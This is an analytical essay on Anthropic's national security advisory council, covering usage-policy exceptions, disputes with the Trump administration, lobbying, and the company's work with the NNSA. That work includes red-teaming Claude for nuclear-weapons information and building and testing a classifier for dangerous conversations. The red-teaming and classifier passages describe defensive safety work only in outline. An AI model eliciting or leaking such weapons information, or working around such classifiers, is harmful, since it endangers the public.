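Some of the boundaries were unclear. Anthropic advertised that Claude would support research on "nuclear deterrence" at Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, under a policy that banned weapons design. Perhaps running a simulation to check whether an old warhead is still safe doesn't count as design. Hruby and Gordon-Hagerty, the two former nuclear weapons chiefs, would be well placed to say where maintenance ends and design begins, and it isn't obvious that anyone at Anthropic was. Anthropic also offered Claude Gov for "strategic planning and operational support", and it was similarly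 unclear when supporting a military operation becomes managing a battlefield.

The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic granted other exceptions. Anthropic limited the 2024 exceptions to models at level 2 on its own scale of how dangerous a model might be. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections of level 3, and it is unclear whether it extended the exceptions to that model.

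On 15 August 2025, twelve days before it announced the Council, Anthropic published a revised usage policy to take effect a month later. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) presents the new section on law enforcement as a clearer statement of the same rules, but the rules on politics changed. The old policy had banned using Claude to advocate any political position or to lobby officials, which would have ruled out much of the work of a congressional office. The new policy banned only deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Anthropic attributed the change to complaints from users and didn't mention Congress.

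### Friction with the White House

The revised policy took effect on 15 September. Two days later, and three weeks after Anthropic announced the Council, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that the company's rules had deepened hostility to it within the Trump administration. Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Claude was the only leading model cleared for some top secret work, so the contractors couldn't simply switch to a competitor.

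Albergotti's sources were two senior officials who spoke anonymously. Anthropic declined to comment. The officials suspected the company of enforcing its rules selectively, based on its politics, and complained that the rules were worded vaguely enough to allow this.

The suspicion that politics shaped the rule itself is weak, because Anthropic had restricted law enforcement uses in June 2024, more than seven months before Donald Trump returned to office. Politics could still have affected how Anthropic enforced the rule, but the officials gave no example of it allowing one agency what it refused another.

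They had a better point about the wording. Anthropic didn't define domestic surveillance, while OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized" monitoring of people, which implies that police with legal authority may do it. American surveillance law has its own narrow definitions, and a government lawyer may not regard buying location records from a data broker as surveillance, while an Anthropic employee reading the company's policy almost certainly would. The two could agree that Claude must never be used for domestic surveillance and still disagree about many cases. Fonzone's advice would have been most useful here, though there is no public sign that Anthropic asked for it.

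Albergotti also presented the case against having such limits at all. An agency that buys Microsoft Office doesn't have to ask whether it may use Excel to count weapons, and officials dislike paying for a product and then discovering what they can't do with it. This is a fair description of how government buys software, but Excel can't read a million messages and pick out the people worth following. Until recently an agency needed a great many analysts to do that, and the cost limited how many people it could watch. A supplier that removes this limit has some reason to care how its product is used.

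The dispute soon widened beyond surveillance. In October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic for wanting more AI regulation. Dario Amodei replied with a long post on 21 October, about eight weeks after the Council was formed. In it he stressed how often the company agreed with the administration and mentioned his July meeting with Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025).

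### How much $200 million was worth

The Pentagon agreement was the largest federal award Anthropic had disclosed, so its size is a useful guide to what the company stood to gain from government sales. Spread evenly over two years, its full ceiling is $100 million a year. The table compares that with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is what the company would take in over a year if it kept earning at its current rate.

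| Date | Annualised revenue | $100 million a year as a share of it | Time needed to take in $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | About $3 billion | 3.3% | 24 days |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | 1.1% | 8 days |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | 0.15% | 27 hours |
| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | 0.12% | 22 hours |

The first figure comes from Ahmad's *Anthropic Hits $3 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Enterprise AI Demand Surges* (2025) and the second from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relied on one unnamed person for the July 2026 figure. The October figure is Anthropic's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that the company scales up 28 days of usage charges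 and a month of subscriptions to a full year. This method makes a fast-growing company look larger, but the shares would be tiny even if the revenue figures were far off.

The comparison may overstate the Pentagon's business, because it assumes that the department would spend the whole $200 million. But it leaves out Anthropic's revenue from agencies that used Claude through Palantir and AWS, for which there is no public total. Those sales would have to be many times larger than the Pentagon agreement to matter much by late 2026.

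Officials' trust in Anthropic as a supplier was worth far more than the agreement. After the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in 2026, Anthropic warned that this could put billions of dollars of revenue in danger, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's ceiling. The potential loss was probably so large because many private companies also sell to the government, and those that depend on defence contracts may drop a supplier the Pentagon has condemned, even for work unrelated to defence. Anthropic had an interest in making the danger sound large while it was fighting the designation. But it also had to be careful about what it told investors, and its prospectus warned them that the government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue and damage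 its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported.

The federal government also has regulatory power over Anthropic. It decides which chips American companies may sell to China, whether states may pass their own AI laws, and whether an American company may offer a model to foreigners. A council of former senators and security officials could be useful on any of these questions, even if it didn't increase sales.

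There is a reasonable case, though, that the contracts mattered for their own sake. Companies charge $1 for a product so that staff get used to it and the agency pays the full price later, and the prototype agreement offered a similar route to something larger. GSA alone oversees more than $110 billion in federal purchases of goods and services. In August 2025, the top row of the table, Anthropic had perhaps a few billion dollars of annual revenue, so a government business of $1 billion a year would have been a very large addition. Its managers couldn't have counted on revenue growing more than twentyfold in the next year and a half.

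## The case that the council gives expert advice, including on safety

On the favourable reading, the Council helps Anthropic sell to intelligence agencies, which is difficult because much of what they need is secret. An engineer without a security clearance can't sit beside an analyst and watch where the work goes wrong, and the analyst can't send over an example, so the company has to guess from speeches and tender documents. Former officials can guess much better, and can also tell the company which of its ideas are lawful and which an agency could run.

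David Cohen, the CIA's former deputy director, might say that analysts already have more leads than they can check and would rather have help checking them. Someone without that experience might see obvious value in a tool that reads intercepted foreign messages and picks out the ones worth an analyst's time.

The tool might also be illegal. In August 2025, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. This collection inevitably includes messages between those foreigners and Americans, so Congress limited "queries", the use of search terms to retrieve Americans' communications. That definition fits a person typing a name into a search box, but a language model could read the entire collection and report whatever looked suspicious, including an American's emails, without anyone entering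 a search term. It isn't clear whether that counts as a query. Cohen and Christopher Fonzone, then the top lawyer for the intelligence agencies' coordinating office, testified at a Senate hearing on renewing Section 702 in June 2023, so they know this argument about as well as anyone outside government.

Even a lawful tool needs a network to host it and a budget to pay for it. Dave Luber, Patrick Shanahan and Jon Tester understand this from their previous jobs. This part of the case is hard to dispute. Defence contractors have paid retired officials for such advice for decades, and a company run by AI researchers presumably needs it more than those contractors do.

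### When security knowledge is safety knowledge

The more ambitious claim is that some members can also give safety advice, because they know about dangers that most AI researchers don't. Jill Hruby and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who each ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), know which facts about nuclear weapons are still worth keeping secret. Libraries have held a great deal of information about nuclear bombs since the 1950s, so a model that refused to discuss any of it would frustrate students without protecting anyone.

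Luber's field is defending against attacks by foreign states. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards. RAND has concluded that full protection against the most capable states isn't yet possible and will take help from the national security community. States also target power grids and water systems, which a model might one day help them break. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme to defend these systems, it noted that state-sponsored hackers had spent years gaining footholds in them. The National Security Agency and its partners reported in February 2024 that Chinese hackers had been inside some American networks for at least five years. Luber took over the agency's cybersecurity directorate a few weeks later.

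Cohen and Fonzone know the law on covert action, which is secret activity abroad that the government doesn't intend to acknowledge. The president must approve each action in writing, and none may aim to influence politics or the media inside the United States. An agency might want to use Claude to polish messages it plans to spread secretly in another country. Anthropic bans disinformation campaigns, but a covert message can be true, and a post written for foreigners can reach Americans within hours. Someone who has reviewed similar proposals would know what to ask before Anthropic agreed.

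Several members also know how agencies fail, which may be the most useful thing they know. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They later adopted written standards that require analysts to describe their sources and state how confident they are. A model that summarises reports can easily drop a phrase such as "with low confidence", and the summary will read better without it. An adviser from the CIA could tell Anthropic to test for such omissions.

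In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its enriched uranium. The alarms worked, but guards had grown used to false ones, many of them set off by animals. Anyone designing a system to flag dangerous conversations with an AI model has the same problem, because frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore real ones.

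The safety argument is weaker for the other six members, who mainly know Congress, procurement or foreign policy. That knowledge is useful, but only about half the Council has spent a career close to the dangers a safety team worries about.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the NNSA is the best evidence that such knowledge can make a model safer. A company can't check on its own whether its model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the important information is secret. It can't tell from how an answer reads whether it is nonsense or contains the one detail that a foreign weapons programme was missing.

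In April 2024 the agency's staff began to "red team" Claude 3 Sonnet, questioning it as a malicious user would to see whether it would reveal dangerous information. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no leading AI model had run in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was to last until February 2025. Anthropic didn't publish the findings because they were sensitive.

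Red teaming only measures a danger, so after a year of tests Anthropic and the agency began to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails. According to Anthropic, the agency drew up a list of indicators that distinguish talk of developing nuclear weapons from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a security classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team, who then turned it into a classifier.

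Anthropic and the agency needed conversations to test the classifier on, but neither could supply real ones, because the agency had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. They used invented conversations instead. The agency gave Anthropic some example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. The agency's experts checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of invented prompts at more than 300.

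The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier labeled the other 5.2% as benign.

These figures also imply that about 73% of the test set was harmful, because all the errors were harmful conversations that the classifier missed, and those errors were 5.2% of the harmful conversations but 3.8% of the whole set. In a set of 300, that is about 220 harmful conversations, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones. The classifier raised no false alarms on the harmless conversations, which is a good result, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in a sample of 80.

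Even a small false-alarm rate matters a great deal when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in a thousand is harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers, like the guards at Y-12, would be dealing mostly with false alarms.

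Anthropic found a mild version of this problem when it tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another tool then summarised many flagged conversations together and correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers. This was a fair test because the testers didn't know the classifier was running, but a real weapons programme would presumably be more careful about its wording.

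Anthropic says the engineering was easier than getting a secretive agency and a private company to work together. That difficulty is a strong argument for hiring former officials. Someone who had run the agency would know which office could approve the release of a list of indicators, what would worry its lawyers, and how to phrase the request, and might have saved the project several months.

### Why the Council can't take the credit

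Hruby took office on 26 July 2021, according to the Department of Energy's *Jill Hruby*, and the University of Arizona gives January 2025 as the end of her term. She was still speaking as administrator on 16 January, so she ran the agency for roughly the first nine months of the testing. In October 2024, President Biden directed the agency, in a memorandum on AI and national security, to lead government-wide testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

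It isn't clear how closely Hruby was involved. The agency had tens of thousands of workers, most of them employed by contractors, and the official who spoke to Axios about the tests was Wendin Smith, who handled counterterrorism and counterproliferation. Hruby had left by the time the two sides began building the classifier. Gordon-Hagerty resigned in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

Anthropic made the classifier public on 21 August 2025, six days before it announced the Council. The project therefore shows that knowledge like Hruby's is relevant to the safety of AI models, but not that the Council has contributed any. If anything, it shows that Anthropic could get this help without a council.

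It also raises a question about what former officials can add. The NNSA could put its current weapons experts to work on a classified network, and it had the authority to decide what to tell Anthropic. A retired administrator can do neither, and because she must keep the secrets she learned in office, she couldn't write out the list of indicators herself. Her knowledge will also slowly go out of date.

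Anthropic has obtained other security expertise directly from governments. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested its systems at various stages of development. In 2026 Anthropic worked with US intelligence agencies to try out Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had restricted access to it. An official told Finley (2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*) that the model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, but added that finding a weakness isn't the same as managing to exploit it. Senator Mark Warner had put it more dramatically at a hearing, saying the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The Council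 had existed for months by then, and Luber would have been a natural person to consult before the exercise, but nobody has reported that Anthropic consulted him.

The best answer to this objection is that direct cooperation depends on the government's goodwill. In March 2026, after Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A former administrator doesn't have to stop giving advice during such a dispute. She could still tell Anthropic's staff which of their tests were naive, even if she couldn't run secret tests for them.

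A nuclear background also doesn't guarantee caution. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at the Hudson Institute*, listed the rapid advance of AI among the reasons her agency was having its most difficult time since the Manhattan Project. She also urged the agency to accept more risk in order to adopt AI and other new technology faster, and to "rebalance the cost-benefit of mistake-free with timely mission delivery". She was talking about ageing factories and late construction projects, and she may well have been right about them. Still, her old job title isn't enough reason to assume that the Council will tell Anthropic to slow down.

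### Traces of the Council's advice

The remit offers little evidence that the council advises on safety, since it doesn't mention catastrophic risk, decisions to release a model, or refusing a customer. Members could still raise any of these, because companies often ask advisers about things outside their formal remit, and former cabinet-level officials tend to offer advice unasked. A better test than the remit is whether any of the council's advice has had a visible effect.

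Web searches for the Council by name found Anthropic's announcement, news coverage of the launch, and one later mention, in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' short biography *Jill Hruby*. The biography lists her place on Anthropic's "Advisory Board" before her years running the U.S. nuclear weapons agency. The searches found no recommendation, joint statement by the members, or technical standard with the Council's name on it.

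Public credit may still exist. Anthropic publishes system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results, and risk reports on the dangers of its models as a whole. Some of these documents are extremely long, and a web search could easily miss a sentence of thanks in one of them. It could also miss one in Anthropic's safety framework or the records of standards bodies.

Anthropic published its revised usage policy twelve days before it announced the Council, so the members had no part in the policy unless they were already advising the company privately. They could have contributed to later work, including the 2026 rewrite of the company's safety framework and the infrastructure-defence programme it launched in October 2026. Luber's expertise closely matches that programme, but this doesn't show that Luber contributed to it, and the searches found no connection.

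### What silence can show

Defenders of the Council can reply that people who advise on national security don't usually publish their advice. Some of it would concern classified projects, and some would be commercially sensitive, such as which agency was unhappy with a competitor's model. If a member persuaded Anthropic to turn down an agency's request, neither the member nor Anthropic would want to announce it, because Anthropic would still hope to sell to that agency. The advice that mattered most for safety might therefore be the least likely to become public.

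This reply is partly right. Secrecy explains why outsiders can't read the Council's advice, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they don't know whether the Council gave any. The tests in the nuclear project took place in a top secret environment and Anthropic withheld the results, yet it still announced that the tests were happening, named the agency and later published the classifier's scores. It could probably also say how often the Council has met and whether it has commented on a safety framework, without revealing what anyone said.

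The Council may have given serious safety advice even though none has been publicly credited to it. Companies rarely thank advisers in public, and a final document doesn't show which ideas came from a remark in a meeting. Public silence is therefore what you would expect if the Council did nothing, but it is also fairly likely if the Council did a lot. Suppose you began by thinking it equally likely that the Council had or hadn't given serious safety advice. If you thought there was a 70% chance of hearing nothing if it had, and a 98% chance if it hadn't, then hearing nothing should lower your estimate that it had from 50% to about 42%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similarly modest change.

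The lack of public reporting matters more to whether people outside Anthropic should feel safer because the Council exists. A safeguard can't reassure people much if they can't tell whether it is operating, however good its members are. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily by publishing a yearly note on how often the Council met and which subjects it discussed.

### Safe use and safe release

Some of the disagreement about the Council arises because people use the word "safety" for two kinds of decision. The first is how a government should use an existing model, such as whether Claude should summarise intercepted messages, who checks the summaries, and whether an agency may use Claude to search Americans' emails. The second is whether a model is safe to build or release at all, which depends on what it can do, how well its safeguards work, and whether it tries to deceive the people in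 charge of it.

The risk of using a model depends on who uses it and for what, as well as on the model itself. An otherwise harmless model can do a lot of damage if an agency relies on it to choose whom to arrest. A model that is too dangerous to release to everyone may still do more good than harm if fewer people can use it. Anthropic, for example, tightly restricted access to Mythos but shared it with technology companies and others trying to secure critical software.

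Most of the members' expertise is in how AI is used. Even Hruby's published work on AI is mainly about use. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which she co-wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, is about whether militaries should put AI into nuclear weapon systems. It covers possible applications and their effects on stability between nuclear powers. That subject is very relevant to a company selling to the Pentagon, but it has little to do with whether the next version of Claude is safe to train.

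The nuclear classifier is an exception because it runs on conversations with ordinary users and reduces a danger that comes from making the model available at all. So security expertise can be relevant to a model's release, at least when the concern is that a new model might make existing threats, such as bombs or hacking, easier to carry out. Such expertise is much less useful for dangers that come from the model's own behaviour.

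Anthropic makes decisions about releasing models under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The company replaced much of the framework in February 2026. Two months later, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trustees. Fontaine can therefore press the company about a dangerous model as a trustee, backed by the Trust's formal powers, whatever happens at the Council.

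The government has since become more involved in the lead-up to model releases. Finley reported that Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before public release, if the developers agree. Several council members know how the security agencies think about such risks and could help Anthropic prepare a model for the examination. They could do that well without considering whether the company should release it.

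## The case that the council provides political access

A simpler explanation for the Council is that Anthropic wanted its members' connections. On this reading, the members' expertise is real but secondary, and the company mainly gained political access, the ability to reach officials and be heard by them.

The Council's timing, membership and publicity are consistent with a goal of political access. Anthropic announced it six weeks after the Pentagon agreement, when the company needed people inside the department to start requesting money for any work that would follow. Four of the eleven members made their names in Congress, which approves that money, and none came from AI research. Anthropic gave the members no stated power over its decisions. It also published their names and former titles, although it could have hired them quietly as consultants if it only wanted advice.

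Early press coverage tended to take this view. Sriram saw the launch as an attempt to deepen ties with Washington and as part of a wider effort by AI companies to shape policy. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* was blunter, describing the Council as Anthropic's way of "locking in its place" in a well-funded national security sector with high demand for computing power.

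The article also suggested that recruits from the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies would help Anthropic secure chips and "policy headroom". The argument about chips is weak, because Anthropic was getting its chips from Amazon and Google, as the article explained, and a former head of the nuclear weapons agency has no obvious influence over how many Amazon makes. Policy headroom is more plausible, if it means fewer government obstacles to building and selling models. Tom's Hardware said the strategy could also drive away some users by tying Claude to the Pentagon.

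### Four things access can mean

An introduction gets a company a meeting that it would otherwise wait months for. For example, a former senator might call an old colleague and ask for half an hour for Anthropic's chief executive. Such introductions depend on personal ties to current officials, so the most useful people are those who left government recently and on good terms. The law restricts some of these contacts for a while after an official leaves.

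An adviser can provide access without contacting anyone, by telling Anthropic whom to approach and how. Dave Luber could warn Anthropic that a particular security office will block a purchase unless it hears about the plan early, and Anthropic's own staff could then contact that office. This form of access is the hardest to separate from expertise. For example, knowing which office could release a list of nuclear indicators would have helped Anthropic both build a safer model and make a sale.

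Members' reputations can influence officials they never contact. An official deciding whether to trust a young AI company with secret data may feel safer if a former deputy director of the CIA has publicly agreed to advise it. Anthropic got most of this benefit on the day it announced the Council, and would have got it even if the Council never met. The lack of news about the Council since then is consistent with this, though here too it is weak evidence.

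The last form is insurance against a change of party. A company with ties to only one party has to build new ones when the other wins, unless it keeps up ties with both. Some members may also return to government. A Democratic president taking office in 2029 could appoint David Cohen, Christopher Fonzone or Jill Hruby to a senior post. Ethics rules would probably keep them out of some decisions about Anthropic, but they would already know the company and perhaps like it.

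The table lists what each member seemed best placed to supply in August 2025, based on their career. There is no public record of any of them supplying it.

| Member | Most plausible forms of access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Introductions, reputation | Served with many sitting Republican senators |
| David S. Cohen | Reputation, insurance | Senior CIA post under a Democratic president |
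| Richard Fontaine | Introductions, reputation | Known in both parties' foreign policy circles |
| Christopher Fonzone | Advice on approach, insurance | Knows which government lawyers have to agree |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Advice on approach, reputation | Ran the nuclear weapons agency, but left after a quarrel |
| Josh Hodges | Introductions | Recently worked for the Speaker of the House |
| Jill Hruby | Advice on approach, insurance | Knows the weapons laboratories and the agency that hires them |
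| Mike Kuiken | Introductions, insurance | Worked for the Democratic leader in the Senate |
| Dave Luber | Introductions, advice on approach | Knows career staff, who usually stay when the president changes |
| Patrick Shanahan | Advice on approach, reputation | Ran Pentagon management and knows the big contractors |
| Jon Tester | Introductions, insurance | Knows the senators who write the defence spending bill |

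This table lists few introductions to the people then running the executive branch, since no member had come from a political post in the second Trump administration. Defenders of the Council can fairly argue that a company that wanted favours from Trump would hire people close to him rather than appoint a council split evenly between the parties.

This objection works well against the cruder version of the access case, in which Anthropic wanted the council to get it access to the White House. It doesn't work against the idea that the council was insurance against a change of party in power, because a company seeking that would want an even split. It only partly works against the idea that members could provide introductions, since Congress also has money and power, and Blunt and Hodges knew the party that controlled it. The insurance would take longer to be useful at the Pentagon, though,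 where the leadership was unlikely to change parties before January 2029.

### Lobbyists

Anthropic also pays lobbyists to win over officials, and it has spent far more on them since the Council was formed. It spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $360,000. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported about $1.6 million for the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put the total for 2025 at $3.1 million, which the company passed in the first six months of 2026.

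Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than the chipmaker Nvidia but only about a third of what Meta spent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the reporting arm of the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more in the third quarter than in the second.

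Much of the lobbying money went on disputes with the government. Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 listed Pentagon procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among its topics, all subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon (Anthropic, 2026). In the second quarter, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models and forced it to take them offline, its lobbyists added Commerce to the offices they contacted. But spending began to rise before the Pentagon dispute became public. By the Washington Examiner's count, the company spent $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025, when it announced the Council.

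Anthropic hires outside lobbying firms with ties to both parties. The Washington Examiner calculated that it had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms with Republican founders, and about $250,000 to Tower 19, a firm aligned with Democrats. In December 2025 it hired another firm, whose lobbyists included former senior aides to House and Senate Republicans (Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, *Lobbying Registration*). It hired three more in the first half of 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has close ties to Trump, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). If Anthropic wanted introductions to the Trump administration, hiring lobbyists was a much more direct way to get them than the Council.

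### Donations and senior hires

The largest sums went to an outside group, Public First Action, a nonpartisan organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The two gifts total more than eleven times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Anthropic (2026) said the group could spend the money only on public education and policy, not on influencing the election of any candidate. This condition has limits, because a gift for one purpose frees an organisation's other money for something else.

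Anthropic's employees and its chief executive can give to election campaigns separately. In April the company set up AnthroPAC, a committee that gives to candidates of both parties from voluntary employee contributions, which are legally limited to $5,000 per person a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

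Anthropic made several senior appointments in the same months. Chris Liddell, who joined the board in February, had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, where he helped oversee technology policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). In July, Teresa Carlson became Anthropic's first global head of public sector. She had run Microsoft's federal sales for a decade and then founded Amazon's cloud business for governments, according to Petersen's *Teresa Carlson Joins Anthropic as Public Sector Head* (2026).

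In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, moved from the Trust to the company's staff as global affairs chief. He manages relations with the US government and reports to Daniela Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

In October Anthropic advertised for someone to build a "presidential engagement" programme for the 2028 election. The hire will offer candidates of both parties briefings on AI policy "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them, run the company's political funding, and plan for the "transition periods", when a president-elect is choosing officials. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*, quoted one technology policy adviser who saw the programme as the start of a relationship with whoever is in the White House in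 2029. Bruce Freed, who runs a group that tracks corporate political spending, said he hadn't seen a company do this so formally, and interpreted it as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation.

### What a council adds to all this

The most obvious advantage council members have over lobbyists is seniority. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists employed by six technology companies, including Anthropic, in early 2026, so congressional offices get many requests for meetings. Most of Anthropic's listed lobbyists who have held government posts were staff members. A former Senate aide can get a meeting with a senator's staff, but a former senator can often meet with the senator.

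Council members also know parts of the government that Anthropic's lobbyists apparently don't contact. In the first quarter of 2026, the lobbyists reported contacting the House, the Senate and the White House, and Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter adds only Commerce and the Treasury. Neither report lists the Pentagon, the Department of Energy or an intelligence agency, although Pentagon procurement was one of the topics. Anthropic was certainly talking to the Pentagon, because the two were negotiating over Claude. Those contacts may not have counted as lobbying, or executives and sales staff who aren't registered lobbyists may have handled them. Shanahan, Luber and Hruby could have helped prepare those executives and staff. Neither report names a Council member as a lobbyist, but members wouldn't be listed just for advising Anthropic's staff.

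In August 2025 Anthropic had no global affairs chief, no political committee and no Carlson, so the Council's eleven well-known members were a large addition to a small Washington operation. By the end of 2026 the company had bought most of the same access elsewhere, on a bigger scale and often from people working for it full time. Ballard Partners could supply introductions, Carlson could advise on how agencies buy, and the presidential programme looks like a more systematic form of insurance than a few former officials from each party. Only the reputation of senior security officials is hard to replace. If Anthropic had relied on the Council for the rest, it evidently wanted more than the Council gave it, though any company in a fight with its own government would want more.

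Carlson's appointment is also relevant to the most common reply to the access case, which is that any supplier to government needs people who know government. When Anthropic hired her, Kate Jensen, its head for the Americas, praised her for being trusted across government, which gives access, and for understanding how governments adopt technology, which is expertise. Jensen apparently valued both, and that seems right for most such hires. A hospital supplier hires former nurses because they know what nurses need and because nurses will listen to them, and few people object.

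The reply is weaker when the supplier also wants the government to change the rules. A hospital supplier doesn't usually ask nurses to decide what its competitors may sell, but Anthropic wants something like this from the government. It lobbies on export controls and AI standards as well as selling to agencies, and the same officials may have a say in both. An adviser who introduces Anthropic to an official for a sale may therefore also help it lobby that official on regulation.

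### The complaint from the left

The access case depends on the assumption that Anthropic and the security establishment have different interests, so one has to win over the other. Jacob Davis's criticism, published in Jacobin on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, doesn't depend on this assumption. He argues that the establishment "didn't have to buy Anthropic" because the two already think alike.

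Davis's evidence is mainly about the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the trustees are there to help it serve humanity, so its choice of trustees indicates what it thinks serving humanity involves. It chose Fontaine. Davis thinks Anthropic is merging with the security establishment as a result, and that the merger includes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has had many supporters in AI safety.

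The Council is at least as strong evidence for this argument as the Trust is. Its remit assumes that the world is safer if America and its allies keep a technological lead. Anthropic already held that view and presumably looked for members who shared it. If so, the usual remedies for improper influence would achieve very little. A former official could disclose every payment, wait out every legal restriction and never call an old colleague, and Anthropic would still hear from eleven people who agree that it should sell to intelligence agencies. The argument would be weaker if the Council included a civil liberties lawyer or a critic of military AI.

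Some of Davis's evidence is much weaker. Fontaine also works for the Trilateral Commission, and Davis brings up a report the commission published in 1975, *The Crisis of Democracy*, which left-wing critics such as Noam Chomsky have attacked ever since. A report that old is very weak evidence of what Fontaine would tell Anthropic. The other three trustees made their names in other fields.

The harder problem for Davis is that Anthropic has refused some requests from the security agencies. It turned down requests involving domestic surveillance in 2025, and in 2026 it let a dispute over military uses escalate to the supply chain risk designation. Davis could fairly answer that people who share a goal still argue over terms, and that Anthropic never stopped wanting to arm the American state with better software. But if a shared outlook is compatible with both serving the Pentagon and defying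 it, it doesn't help much in predicting what Anthropic will do when an agency asks for something dangerous.

### The complaint from the right

Trump's allies have made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic sides with the Democrats. David Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The Washington Examiner reported that he also accused Anthropic of hiring liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

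The complaint about staff has some merit. Two of the three lobbyists Anthropic newly listed in early 2026 had served in Joe Biden's administration until its last month, one as a White House liaison to the Senate and the other at the Pentagon. Cohen, Fonzone and Hruby came to the Council from the same administration. But the complaint leaves out the other half of the Council and the larger payments to Republican lobbying firms.

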